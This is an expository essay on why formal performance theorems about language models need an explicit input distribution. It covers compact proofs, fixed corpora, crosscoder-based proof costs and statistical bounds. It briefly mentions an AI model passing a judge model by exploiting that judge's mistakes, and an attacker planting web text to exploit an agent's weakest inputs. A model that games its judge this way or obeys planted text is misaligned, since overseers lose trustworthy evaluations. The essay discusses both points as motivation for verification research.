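# Specifying the input distribution in proofs about language models

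## What a proof about a language model says, and where the input distribution enters

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens (common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks), all of which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A finite sequence of tokens is a token string. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. The trained model is then a mathematical function that maps a token string to one number for each token in the vocabulary. The same string always gives the same numbers, and the token with the highest number is the model's prediction. Chat products often add some randomness when they pick the next token, but only after the function has computed these numbers.

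A language model with fixed weights is a fixed function, so anyone who has the weights can try to prove theorems about it, just as computer scientists prove that a sorting routine always returns a sorted list. The sorting theorem is easy to state because "sorted" has an exact definition and the routine should succeed on every list. A language model gets some strings right and others wrong, so a useful theorem will usually concern how well it does overall. Stating such a theorem requires a score, which is a rule that compares the model's output with the correct answer and returns a number. Accuracy gives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Log-loss is finer-grained because it depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct token.

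Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the general form of such a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \;\ge\; b$$

Here t is a token string, M(t) is what the model returns for it, l is the correct answer (the label), and f is the score. D is the input distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label, and E is the average under those probabilities. The formula means that the model's expected score over D is at least the number b. A statement of this form is a performance theorem. It applies only to one model with its particular weights, not to other models trained with the same recipe. The score f can be anything with a formal definition. Gross and colleagues use accuracy, and note that moving to log-loss takes only a little more work. Their argument treats the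 weights as real numbers, while a computer rounds, and they defer bounding the difference.

### What D supplies

In this formula, D determines which strings the theorem covers, since a string with probability zero has no effect on the average. It also determines how much each covered string counts. Because D is a distribution over pairs, it determines the correct answer for each string as well. When every string has exactly one correct answer, this assignment of answers is a label rule.

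A small example shows the jobs separately. The vocabulary has two tokens, 0 and 1, and the inputs are the four strings of length two. The task is to output the larger of the two tokens in the string. The model always outputs the second token, so it is wrong only on 10. The three right-hand columns of the table give three choices of weights for the four strings.

| String | Correct answer | Model's answer | Equal weights | 10 is rare | 10 is common |
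|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| **Accuracy** | | | **75%** | **99%** | **30%** |

The model and its four answers are the same in all three columns. Only the weights differ, and "accuracy at least 90%" is true for the middle choice and false for the other two. Accuracy also depends on the label rule and on which strings D covers. With equal weights, the model would be perfect if the task were to repeat the second token, and right half the time if the task were to repeat the first. If the model still repeats the last token of longer strings, and D instead weights the eight strings of length three equally, the model fails on 010, 100 and 110, and its accuracy drops to five in eight.

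The label part of D is less trivial when the task is to predict the next token of a text, because the same opening words can continue in several ways. One string then appears in several pairs, each with its own probability. Even the best possible predictor therefore has less than 100% accuracy, and its accuracy depends only on D.

Of the three, the weights on the inputs are the easiest to change once a proof exists. Gross and colleagues split their proofs into a part that bounds the model's score on the worst input in each group (the case bound) and a much simpler part that averages the case bounds by the probability of each group. New weights change only the averaging. Gross and colleagues add that the result may be poor if the new distribution is far from the one the proof was designed for. In the two-token example, suppose the proof puts 00 and 11 in one group and 01 and 10 in another.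 The case bounds are 1 and 0, because the second group contains the failure. Under the middle column of the table, the second group has probability 0.34. The proof is still valid, but its groups are badly chosen for that D, so it guarantees only 66% accuracy for a model whose accuracy is 99%.

### Why a theorem needs D in writing, and a measurement does not

Without D, the left-hand side of the inequality has no value to compare with b. If D is left as an unspecified symbol, the theorem has to hold for every D, including one that puts all its weight on the model's worst string. The best b is then the score on that string, which is 0 in the example. Proving a better bound requires some fact about D, and a proof can use only stated facts. AI systems now produce proofs in quantity. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* of October 2026 presents a batch of new results, many of them also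 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. But a proof still needs a statement, and nobody has a formula for D when the input is ordinary text.

Measuring a success rate requires much less information than proving one, because it doesn't require knowing the probability of any prompt. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying systems built from language models, describes the usual procedure, which is to draw N prompts independently from the input distribution, run the system on each, and count the number k of acceptable responses. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934), then uses only N and k to compute a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. If the system responds acceptably to all of 1,000 sampled prompts, the range is about 99.6% to 100%.

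The method does not need a formula for the input distribution D because the theorem behind it holds for every distribution. The theorem guarantees that if the sampling were repeated, the interval would contain the model's true accuracy in at least 95 of 100 repetitions, on average. It does not guarantee that the interval from any one sample contains the true accuracy. It also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the distribution of interest, which depends on how they were collected. A performance theorem has no such 5% chance of error, but it requires an explicit definition of D.

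A distribution can be "on the page" in more than one sense, and computer scientists distinguish these senses by what one can do with the distribution. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014) defines two oracles for a distribution D. An evaluation oracle takes an element and returns its probability under D, and a sampling oracle returns a random element drawn from D, independently of earlier calls. Someone who has only a finite set of samples and cannot get more has weaker access than either oracle gives. *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* (2022) combines all three in one definition, in which a learning algorithm has access to samples from an unknown D and must, with high probability, output either an evaluator or a generator (a program that samples) for some distribution close to D.

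For proofs the difference is large:

- **A formula for the probabilities.** This is what the theorem wants. If the set of inputs is finite, one can in principle compute the expected score exactly. Gross and colleagues point out that even some infinite sets of inputs allow this, provided that the probability function is computable and the set satisfies a technical condition (compactness).
- **A program that samples.** The program also defines D exactly. If it turns r random bits into a string, then the probability of a string is the share of the 2^r bit patterns that produce it. So one can write the theorem down. Proving it may be another matter, since a program that consumes 200 random bits has 2^200 patterns, and nothing guarantees a shortcut.
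- **A pile of samples.** The pile supports a measurement. It does not determine the distribution behind it, because many different distributions could have produced the same pile.

In general, a formula for a distribution's probabilities is not strictly better than a sampler, and having one does not guarantee that you can get the other. Moni Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* recalls an example in which an efficient algorithm can learn to generate from a distribution but learning to evaluate its probabilities is computationally infeasible. It then presents a class of distributions for which evaluation is feasible and generation is not.

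Even a formula for the probability of each string may not be enough in practice. A proof that handles strings in groups needs the probability of each whole group, and summing it string by string requires the computation that grouping was meant to avoid. The 2014 paper has a stronger oracle for roughly this purpose, which returns the total weight of all elements up to a given one. Uniform distributions are convenient here because a group's probability is its size divided by the total number of strings.

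### Brute-force proofs, compact proofs and vacuous bounds

Once D is fixed, a proof in the style of Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain computation, run on the weights of any model of the right shape, never returns more than that model's true expected score. The second is the record of running that computation on the model in question, which gives the number b. The general argument is short compared with the weights of even a small model, so the proof is about as long as the computation.

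The most obvious proof, called brute force, runs the model on every input in the distribution and averages the scores. Its b is exactly the model's expected score, and no other proof can give a better b. The problem is the amount of computation. Gross and colleagues could use brute force on a toy task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, because there are only about 17 million possible strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 strings of just ten tokens.

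At the other end is the proof that the model's accuracy is at least 0%, which takes one line and holds for every model and every D. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, places these two proofs at opposite corners of a plot of proof length against tightness in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A bound that is true but uninformative, like this one, is called vacuous. A long and careful proof can also give a vacuous bound.

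Compact proofs lie between the corners. They take much less computation to check than the brute-force proof of the same kind of statement, because they use knowledge of how the model works. For example, suppose the model that repeats the last token is given strings of twenty 0s and 1s, all equally likely. The task is still to output the largest token. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 1,048,576 strings. But if we can see from the weights that the model always repeats its last token, we can prove without running it that it is right on every string that ends in 1. Half of all strings end in 1, so the accuracy is at least 50%. The true accuracy is higher by about one string in a million, because the model is also right on the string of all 0s.

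The proof also used the fact that half of D's weight lies on strings that end in 1. Without a way to compute that share, someone with the same understanding of the model would know exactly when it succeeds but could not give a value for b.

For real networks, unlike this one, a compact proof usually gives a looser bound. According to ARC, this is because a proof has to allow for every way the parts of the network might interact, including interactions that are incidental to what the network does. Whatever the proof's author doesn't understand goes into an error term, which has to be given its worst-case value. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a proof of low loss built on a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activity of many layers of a model as a combination of a limited number of features. At each layer, the bound on the error is the previous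 layer's bound multiplied by the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, plus a new error from the layer itself. If each of ten layers could double a difference, the bound on an initial error of 0.01 would grow to more than 10, even without any new errors. Actual errors may mostly cancel, but the proof can't rely on this. With current crosscoders, the bound for the full model is vacuous, though the bound for a single layer of the kind the paper studies most closely is not.

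ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, and it works instead on heuristic explanations, which estimate the error terms that a proof would bound. That may well be right, but compounding errors are a separate obstacle from specifying D. They would defeat a compact proof about a large model even if D were a simple formula, and the expected score would be undefined without D even if we understood the model perfectly. Estimating expected accuracy also requires D, because expected accuracy is an average over inputs. In the crosscoder paper, the brute-force proof runs the model on every datapoint of a dataset and records the computation, so D is a finite list of texts.

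## Why natural text has no formal distribution

People use "the distribution of natural text" to mean a finite list of texts, a random process that supposedly produces text, or the inputs that a deployed model will receive from its users. On the second meaning, any list of texts is only a sample of what the process could produce. The three meanings are easy to confuse because the same documents can serve as evidence about all of them, but each leaves unspecified something different that a performance theorem needs.

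### The texts that exist

The most concrete way to define a distribution over natural text is to give each string a probability equal to its share of all existing text. Anyone using this definition has to decide whether that text includes private messages, deleted pages, source code, product listings generated from a database, and speech that nobody wrote down. They also have to choose a date and decide where one text stops and the next begins and how often to count copies.

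Whether a theorem is true can depend on whether duplicate texts are counted. Suppose a web crawl finds ten pages, six of which carry the same news article, and a model answers correctly on the article but fails on the other four pages. Its accuracy is 60% over all ten pages, but 20% over the five texts that remain after removing duplicates.

Building a real corpus takes many more decisions of this kind. FineWeb2 is a web corpus documented in 2025 by a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The team started from nearly 100 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies part of the web. Their software guessed the language of each page, removed near-copies, and discarded pages that failed quality filters, whose thresholds differ by language. About 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages remained. The team left English to an earlier corpus of theirs,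 so an ordinary English page has a probability of about zero under FineWeb2. They chose filters partly by training models on the results and comparing scores, so a page's weight depends on how useful such pages are for training. They also describe a step that puts back extra copies of some documents after deduplication, which changes the weights again without adding new texts.

Each of these choices is defensible, and each gives a different D. Once a team has made all of them, D is exactly defined, but only as the distribution of the resulting corpus, so every text outside that corpus has probability zero.

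### Text as the output of a random process

We can give unseen texts a probability too by assuming that a random process generates text and that the corpus is a sample of its output. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, models a source of messages this way. The source produces symbols one at a time, with probabilities that may depend on earlier symbols. Shannon's examples include written English, German and Chinese.

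He then built a series of imitations of English. The crudest uses letters and spaces with equal probability, a better one uses each letter with its usual frequency, and later ones use the frequencies of letter pairs, letter triples, words and word pairs. His word-pair sample contains "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He produced the letter-pair sample without a frequency table. He opened a book at random and picked a letter, then opened it at another page, read until he met that letter, and wrote down the one after it. The result resembles English because the book is in English, and a different book would have given slightly different probabilities.

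Shannon assumed, except where he said otherwise, that a source is ergodic, which roughly means that all long sequences from it have the same statistics. The share of the letter A in one endless text then equals the probability of A in the source, so one long enough sample is enough to estimate the probabilities. Written English isn't like this, because the statistics of a cookbook and a court judgment differ however long the two texts get. Shannon's theory covers such cases with a mixed source, which picks one of several ergodic sources, say one of two with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and then stays with it indefinitely. But no single text, however long, contains any information about the 0.2 and the 0.8. Estimating them requires counting many texts, which brings back all the decisions about which texts to include.

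Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon tried to measure one property of the process, its entropy. This is the average number of bits that each letter adds once the reader knows the text before it, in the limit as the amount of known text grows without end. He had a person guess passages from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson letter by letter and recorded how many guesses each letter took. With about 100 letters of context, he estimated that the entropy lay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He added that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry were generally harder to guess, and that over paragraphs and chapters the quantities become "more erratic and uncertain" and depend more on the type of text. So it's unclear whether "English" has a single limit. Even if it does, the entropy only summarises D in one number, and a performance theorem requires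 the probabilities themselves.

The linguist Noam Chomsky rejected the idea of assigning probabilities to sentences. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he compared *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* with the same words in reverse order. Presumably nobody had ever written either string, so he argued that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical. In 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless". Manning's *Probabilistic syntax* (2003) quotes this passage as the dominant view among theorists of syntax. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, reconstructs the argument as saying that a new sentence must have probability zero on every interpretation Chomsky knew, yet people produce new sentences all the time.

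Norvig replies that a model can give a new sentence a nonzero probability by reserving some probability for sequences that don't appear in its training data. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira did this with a small model trained on newspaper text, and it gave Chomsky's grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

Chomsky's point has failed as an argument against statistical models of language, and today's language models give every string a nonzero probability. But part of the problem remains for proofs. Two models that reserve probability for unseen strings in different ways will assign different probabilities to the same unseen string, and someone has to say which one belongs in D. The random process that generates text would settle this, if there is one, but counting existing texts can't because the count is zero.

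### Doubts that there is a distribution behind the data

Machine learning courses usually take the data-generating process for granted. University of Edinburgh lecture slides on *Generalization*, for example, state the standard assumption that an unknown distribution D exists and that training and test data are independent draws from it.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, deny that such true distributions exist. Defining the true distribution as the frequencies in a whole population, such as everyone in the UK, requires choosing a time period. For people with an unusual combination of attributes, the rate of some event can differ a lot between a ten-year and a twenty-year window. Höltgen and Williamson also imagine a credit database in which only three people share a very favourable profile, and two of them happened to default. The population's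 "true" probability of default for that profile is then two in three, which no sensible lender would use.

Text is an extreme case of the same problem. Apart from copied passages, most long strings in existing texts occur only once, so in that population the token that followed such a string has probability 1.

Höltgen and Williamson propose reasoning about finite populations instead of a distribution, and they adapt a classical theorem of learning theory to do so. If a large enough training set is chosen from a finite set of examples, then for the great majority of possible choices, the error on the chosen examples is close to the error on the rest. This result is about counting and assumes no random process behind the examples. They grant that a generating distribution can be a useful idealisation for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators. It also suits the task of finding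 the largest of four numbers, which Gross and colleagues gave to toy transformers (tiny versions of the networks behind today's language models), because a program really does draw those numbers uniformly at random. The later version of the paper, *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions in the Social World* (2026), limits its advice against assuming such a distribution to social settings, which surely include text that people write for each other.

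Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify the assumption of independent draws from one distribution, even in principle. It's easy to see why. An observer only ever has one finite batch of data, and any batch is compatible with independent draws from some distribution, for example the one that gives equal weight to each member of the batch. It is also compatible with countless processes of other kinds. Their alternative compares two concrete datasets:

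$$L(S_{\text{out}}, f) \;\le\; L(S_{\text{in}}, f) + \text{dissim}(S_{\text{out}}, S_{\text{in}})$$

Here f is the trained model (earlier it was the score), L is its average error on a dataset, S_in is the data at hand, S_out is the new data, and the last term measures how dissimilar the two datasets are. The formula contains no probabilities, though assumptions about how the data arise can be used at the end to argue that the last term is small. The paper works this out for methods much simpler than a language model, such as support vector machines. For a theorem about future text, the difficulty is now in the dissimilarity term, which depends on data that nobody has yet.

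One reply from defenders of the distribution is that it is a model like any other and needn't be real to be useful. They add that learning algorithms designed around it predict new data well, so something in the world must be stable. Recht (2025), in the blog post *Metascience of pull requests*, agrees that the algorithms work but doesn't credit statistics. He argues that practitioners invented the habit of testing on held-out data, and that statistics "doesn't explain why this is successful at all". The post also quotes Jessica Hullman's worry that critics of statistical reporting who offer no other way to align claims with evidence seem to be saying that all is well as it is. Recht's alternative is open code, data and models, so that anyone can rerun the test. That is a reasonable rule for research, but it yields no theorem about texts outside the test.

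Some people think that natural text has an unknown distribution D, and others think that no such distribution exists. This disagreement matters little for a performance theorem, because neither side can write D down.

### What a deployed model receives

A guarantee for a product may only need to cover the inputs that users will send, rather than text in general. The provider has good records of past inputs, but a log of last month's prompts is a finite list like any other corpus, and next month's prompts will differ. People will ask about new events, new groups of customers will arrive, and software companies will connect the model to kinds of documents it has never received before. A lecturer whose course is on MIT OpenCourseWare says that the textbook case, in which training and test data have the same distribution, is "never true in the real world". As the two-token example showed, changing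 only how likely each input is can ruin a model's accuracy.

Inputs also depend on the model. In a chat, the second input normally contains the user's first question, the model's answer, and the user's reaction to that answer. A model with different weights would have given a different answer and so received a different second input. The input distribution D is therefore D_M, which changes with the model M, and comparing two models by expected score means scoring them on different sets of conversations. Writing down D_M requires the probability of every possible human reply to every possible answer. The model also changes inputs more slowly across conversations, as users stop asking for what it does badly and ask for more of what it does well.

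When a model works as an agent, it calls programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and their output becomes part of its next input. D then includes whatever is on the web that day, some of it written by other models. It may also include text placed there by an attacker who has studied how this particular model responds. The attacker looks for the strings on which the model does worst, and no probability distribution chosen in advance describes what he will find.

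### Undefined, unknown, and too large to learn

A loaded die has a distribution even if we don't know it, and we can estimate it better with more throws. The share of natural text that is about cooking is undefined until somebody decides what counts as natural text, which data alone can't determine. Most of the gaps described above come from missing definitions like this one, and we can close them by making such decisions. It is harder to say whether the distribution of a deployed model's future inputs is unknown or undefined, because those inputs depend on things that people and programs have yet to do.

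Even if a true D exists and never changes, it would have to be learned from samples. Learning an arbitrary distribution over k outcomes to a fixed accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to k. Suppose the outcomes are divided into k/2 pairs, and D gives one outcome in each pair probability 2/k and the other zero, with no pattern to which is which. Each sample reveals which outcome has nonzero probability in one pair. After k/20 samples, the learner knows this for at most a tenth of the pairs and can only guess at the others.

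GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^100, or about 2^1562, possible strings of 100 tokens. A quadrillion tokens of text, cut into strings of that length, would give about 2^43 samples.

Natural text isn't arbitrary, and a learner that knew its structure would need far fewer samples. For example, Shannon's letter-pair source with 27 symbols has only 729 probabilities to estimate. But the structure has to be a stated assumption of the theorem, which then covers only text that has it.

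Measuring the average score avoids this problem, because the number of samples needed does not depend on k. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 independent samples are enough to estimate accuracy to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, whether there are four possible strings or 2^1562.

Accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much a rare string can affect the average. Log-loss has no upper limit, so a very rare string with an enormous loss could be missing from every sample and still dominate the average. *Distribution Free M-estimation* (Areces and Duchi, 2026) studies a related question for a broad class of estimation problems and determines exactly which can be solved without any assumptions about the data.

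Unlike the theorem, a measurement of accuracy has a clear meaning even when "natural text" is undefined, because it applies to whatever the sampling procedure draws from. For example, two thousand prompts picked at random from last month's log give an estimate of accuracy on that log. A larger sample from the same log wouldn't show whether the estimate holds for next month's prompts.

### Missing labels

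In next-token prediction, the text contains the correct answer, so a distribution D over texts also defines the labels. But for the properties people most want guaranteed, such as truth and harmlessness, specifying the inputs does not specify the labels. An exact list of a million prompts, for example, doesn't determine which responses are true or harmless. A few tasks have a formal rule for correctness, such as arithmetic, code that must pass given tests, and proofs in Lean, but nobody has one for truth in general.

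Harmlessness is even harder to define formally because it can depend on facts that are not in the string. A nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about the lethal dose of a drug, and no rule that takes only the prompt and response as input can judge both cases correctly.

Measurements avoid this problem by having people rate sampled responses, which gives an estimate of how often raters approve. A proof can't use raters, but it could use a second language model with fixed weights as the judge. Because the judge is an exact function, the score would have a formal definition and the theorem would be well-posed. The theorem would also be harder to prove, since the proof would have to reason about two networks. It would guarantee only that the judge approves, which a model can also achieve by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

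## Taking a fixed corpus as the distribution

One way to obtain a formal D is to stop looking for a distribution behind natural text and use a particular pile of it. Take a list of N texts, freeze it, and give every text on the list probability 1/N. The performance theorem is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(M, x_i) \;\le\; b$$

where x_i is the i-th text and L is the model's average log-loss on the tokens of that text. The inequality points the other way from the general form because a low loss is good. For accuracy it would read "at least b". Every symbol now has an exact meaning. The texts supply the labels, and a text that appears twice on the list counts twice. The author of the theorem still has to decide whether texts or tokens count equally. If a model is right on 9 of the 10 tokens of a short text and on half of the 990 tokens of a long one, its accuracy is 70% per text and about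 50% per token.

Running the model on every text in the corpus proves the theorem by brute force. Anyone who has run a fixed model on a fixed benchmark has in effect carried out such a proof, rounding errors aside. A developer could do the same for the whole training set. Training runs the model forwards and backwards on each text, which takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward run, so the proof would take about a third of the computation of one training pass. The training run can't itself serve as the proof because the weights change throughout it.

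Brute force can also cover only part of the corpus. Suppose a model is right on 900,000 of a million test items. Running it on 450,000 of the items it gets right proves an accuracy of at least 45% on the full set, because the proof can count every skipped item as a failure. A compact proof therefore has to give a better bound than this for the same amount of computation. Skipping texts is harder with log-loss, since the loss on a skipped text might be enormous.

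### A proof built from a crosscoder

Jason Gross, first author of the 2024 paper on compact proofs, described a candidate in a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. The candidate uses a crosscoder, the auxiliary network from the first section, which Anthropic's interpretability researchers introduced on their Transformer Circuits Thread. As a language model processes a token, it keeps a running list of numbers, the activations, which each layer reads and adds to. The crosscoder represents the token's activations at every layer with the same few features from a large dictionary, which lets a proof go from one layer to the next.

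Before the proof starts, someone runs the model on the whole corpus and records which features are active on each token and how strongly. This takes at least as much compute as brute force. But Gross counts only the compute needed to check a proof, and the list of features is part of the proof, so the compute used to produce it isn't counted. The proof is valid even if the list has errors, because wrong entries only make the later error terms larger. With 20 active features per token, a dictionary of 32,768 features and 16 bits for each strength, the list takes about 78 bytes per token, compared with 2 bytes for the token itself.

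The checker then computes the loss that the model would have if the crosscoder were exactly right. It decodes the listed features into last-layer activations, skipping the layers in between, and multiplies these activations by the model's output table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

The checker must still bound the distance between the real activations and the decoded ones. This is easy at the input, where it can decode the first layer's input features and compare the result with the numbers the model actually assigns to each token. As the first section described, each layer then stretches the existing error and adds a new one. Computing the new error separately for each text would in effect mean running the model on every text again, so Gross proposes computing it for each feature instead.

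That is hard because a layer's response to several features together is not always the sum of its responses to each one. For example, a common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If feature A contributes 3 to the unit's input and feature B contributes −2, the unit outputs 3 for A alone, 0 for B alone, and 1 for both together. The proposal is to treat each unit as if it responded only to its strongest feature and count the other contributions as error. In the example, the estimate is 3 and the error allowance is 2, which is exactly the difference between the estimate and the true output of 1. The checker has to know how much each feature can disturb each other feature, so it examines features in pairs. Examining larger groups would give tighter bounds but longer proofs.

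### What the crosscoder proof would cost

Let T be the number of tokens in the corpus, n the number of features, and P the cost of running the model on one token, which is roughly one operation per weight. Let d be the length of the activation list and v the size of the vocabulary, so that the output table has d × v entries. Then, following Gross's estimate,

$$\text{brute force} \approx T \cdot P \qquad\qquad \text{crosscoder proof} \approx T \cdot d\,v \;+\; n^2 \cdot P$$

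In the crosscoder proof, the first term is the computation for a light pass over the data, and the second is the computation for pairs of features. If the light pass takes almost none, the proof saves computation once T is larger than n². With 32,768 features, n² is about 1.07 billion. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical model with 7 billion weights, an activation list of 4,096 numbers and GPT-2's vocabulary, for which a light pass takes about 3% as much computation as a full one. Amounts are in billions of runs of the model on one token.

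| Tokens in the corpus | Brute force | Crosscoder proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1 | 1.08 | 11 times dearer |
| 1.1 billion | 1.1 | 1.1 | break-even |
| 10 billion | 10 | 1.4 | 7 times cheaper |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 31 | 32 times cheaper |

The light pass saves less in small models. In the smallest GPT-2, the output table holds about 39 million of the 124 million weights, so the break-even point rises to about 1.6 billion tokens and the saving can never exceed a factor of about three. The break-even point also rises quickly with the number of features, reaching a trillion tokens for a dictionary of a million features.

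Gross and Filan tried to estimate the balance during the interview but gave up, leaving it as an exercise for listeners. Gross said that it would be "slightly embarrassing" if the crosscoder saved nothing over brute force, and that this might be the case. He also expected the bounds to be vacuous unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. Brute force on a corpus of a million texts with 1,000 tokens each takes a billion single-token runs, while the pairs from a million features take a trillion. On this estimate, a crosscoder detailed enough for a useful bound would make the proof longer than the brute-force proof.

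Gross would like the computation needed to check a proof to scale with the number of parameters plus the number of data points, whereas brute force scales with their product. For 7 billion weights and 10 billion tokens, that would take about four billion times less computation. He says he and his collaborators roughly achieved this scaling for one part of a toy network that does modular addition (arithmetic with remainders). Checking a proof about a corpus takes at least as much computation as reading every data point, because no formula can stand in for the list. Proofs about toy tasks don't have this limit. Gross and colleagues guaranteed about 95% accuracy on the largest-of-four task, for models that were 99.9% accurate on average, with some four million times fewer operations than brute force. They could do this because they knew how many strings were in each group without listing them.

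*Interactions between crosscoder features*, which came out of the project Gross described, reports progress on the plan. The main experiments use a small model that writes children's stories and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. With so few features, covering the pairs takes only about 2.4 million runs, and the difficulty is the size of the errors. On average, the strongest feature supplies only 30% of the total input to a unit (counting negative contributions as positive), so the other 70% goes into the error term. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the weaker contributions raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with essentially no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error.

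That is real progress on one error term, but a more basic problem is that the crosscoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, especially in the last layer. When the researchers replaced the real activations with its reconstruction, it recovered on average over 90% of the first layer's contribution to reducing loss, but only 13% of the last layer's. A proof has to account for this error even if it bounds the interactions well. The paper also picks the strongest feature separately for each token. A proof that bounds each pair of features once for the whole corpus can't yet do this, though the researchers think an extension may be possible. They have no complete treatment yet for attention, which moves information between tokens, or for layer normalization, which rescales the activations.

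Gross doubts that anyone will get much further with deployed models. Unless developers retrain a model to make it easier to interpret, he expects a non-vacuous proof to amount to running it and merging a few nearly identical cases, such as the same text with one word capitalised differently. A corpus with near-copies removed, such as FineWeb2, will have fewer of these cases.

### From the corpus to other text

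The corpus theorem covers no text outside the list. A lookup table that stores the right answer for every text in the corpus and fails on all others would satisfy it perfectly. Getting from the corpus to other text takes an extra assumption, and the usual one is that the texts are independent draws from some population. Hoeffding's inequality then says, for any score between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big[\text{corpus average} - \text{population average} \ge \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

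For 100,000 texts and a one-in-a-million risk that the bound fails, ε is √(13.8/200,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. So if a proof establishes 90% accuracy on the corpus, the accuracy on the population is at least about 89.2%, unless the corpus drawn was so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the texts are drawn independently, even if the population exists. Suppose the 100,000 texts come from 1,000 randomly chosen websites, 100 from each, and pages from one site tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the corpus is then equivalent to only 1,000 independent draws, and ε grows to 8.3 points.

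The inequality also requires that the model was fixed before anyone drew the texts. This rules out the training set, which is the corpus that *Interactions between crosscoder features* has in mind when it asks for a proof of low loss. Training has fitted the weights to exactly those texts. A classical result, often called an Occam bound, covers this case at a price:

$$\varepsilon \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

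B is the number of bits needed to write the model down in a code chosen in advance, and δ is the accepted risk. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each give a B of 112 billion. The result is then vacuous unless the corpus has over 39 billion independent texts, and FineWeb2 has about 5 billion. If the same model could be written in 10 million bits, 5 billion texts would give an ε of 2.6 points.

Bounding the rate of failures that never occur in the corpus takes a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent texts is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so zero failures in N texts gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 texts, the bound is 3 in 100,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have 3,000 failures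 daily, even if its users' inputs came from the same population as the corpus.

None of these calculations depends on how the corpus average was found. A tester who runs the model on the 100,000 texts gets the exact average and can subtract the same 0.8 points. A compact proof gives a lower figure because its bound is looser, and the 0.8 points must still be subtracted. So for a claim about the population, plain testing gives the same kind of guarantee with a higher number.

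Testing is hard to improve on even for a claim about the corpus alone. Suppose the corpus has a billion texts. A tester can pick 100,000 of them with a random number generator and estimate the average to within 0.8 points, using a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to check every text. The independence assumption holds here because the tester draws the texts at random.

A proof is still useful when the claim is about rare cases. If a sample of 100,000 texts contains no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 30,000 failing texts in the corpus of a billion. A proof that there are none removes that possibility, and if the billion texts were independent draws, it would lower the limit on the population's failure rate to 3 in a billion. A proof can also account for rare texts with an enormous log-loss, which a sample can miss. A brute-force run would settle these questions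 too, so a compact proof is worth having only if it takes less computation than that run and its error terms are small enough to exclude every failure, which current crosscoders don't come close to achieving.

### Whether a short proof can make up for a weak statement

Gross told Filan that the exact statement matters less the shorter its proof is. A long proof can consist of checking the texts in the corpus one by one, and its reader learns only that the statement is true. A much shorter proof has to use some fact about how the model works, and a person can learn that fact by reading the proof, perhaps with the help of a program that translates it.

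Gross's example is a deliberately poor stand-in for safety, in which another model that need not be very trustworthy judges the outputs safe. Proving that the outputs pass would guarantee little. But a compact proof would show which parts of the original model lead to the approval, and Gross hopes that the same parts matter for safety in the ordinary sense. The reader could then judge whether the outputs pass because they are good or because they exploit the judging model. Gross also argues that proofs help when an AI system writes the explanation, because a proof's length and the tightness of its bound are hard to fake.

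The argument depends on a link between brevity and generalisation, which Gross offers as a general pattern or hypothesis. The Occam bound is a proven version of such a link, but it concerns the length of the model's description, while Gross measures the length of the computation that checks a proof. These two lengths can differ greatly, as he points out. A very short program with a loop can take a very long time to run.

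Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give him partial support from the philosophy of science. They treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is true, and they call compact proofs a promising approach. But they also warn that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently, and they list fit to the data at hand and fit to future data as separate virtues. A short proof about a corpus fits the data at hand by construction, but its fit to future data has to be checked on that data.

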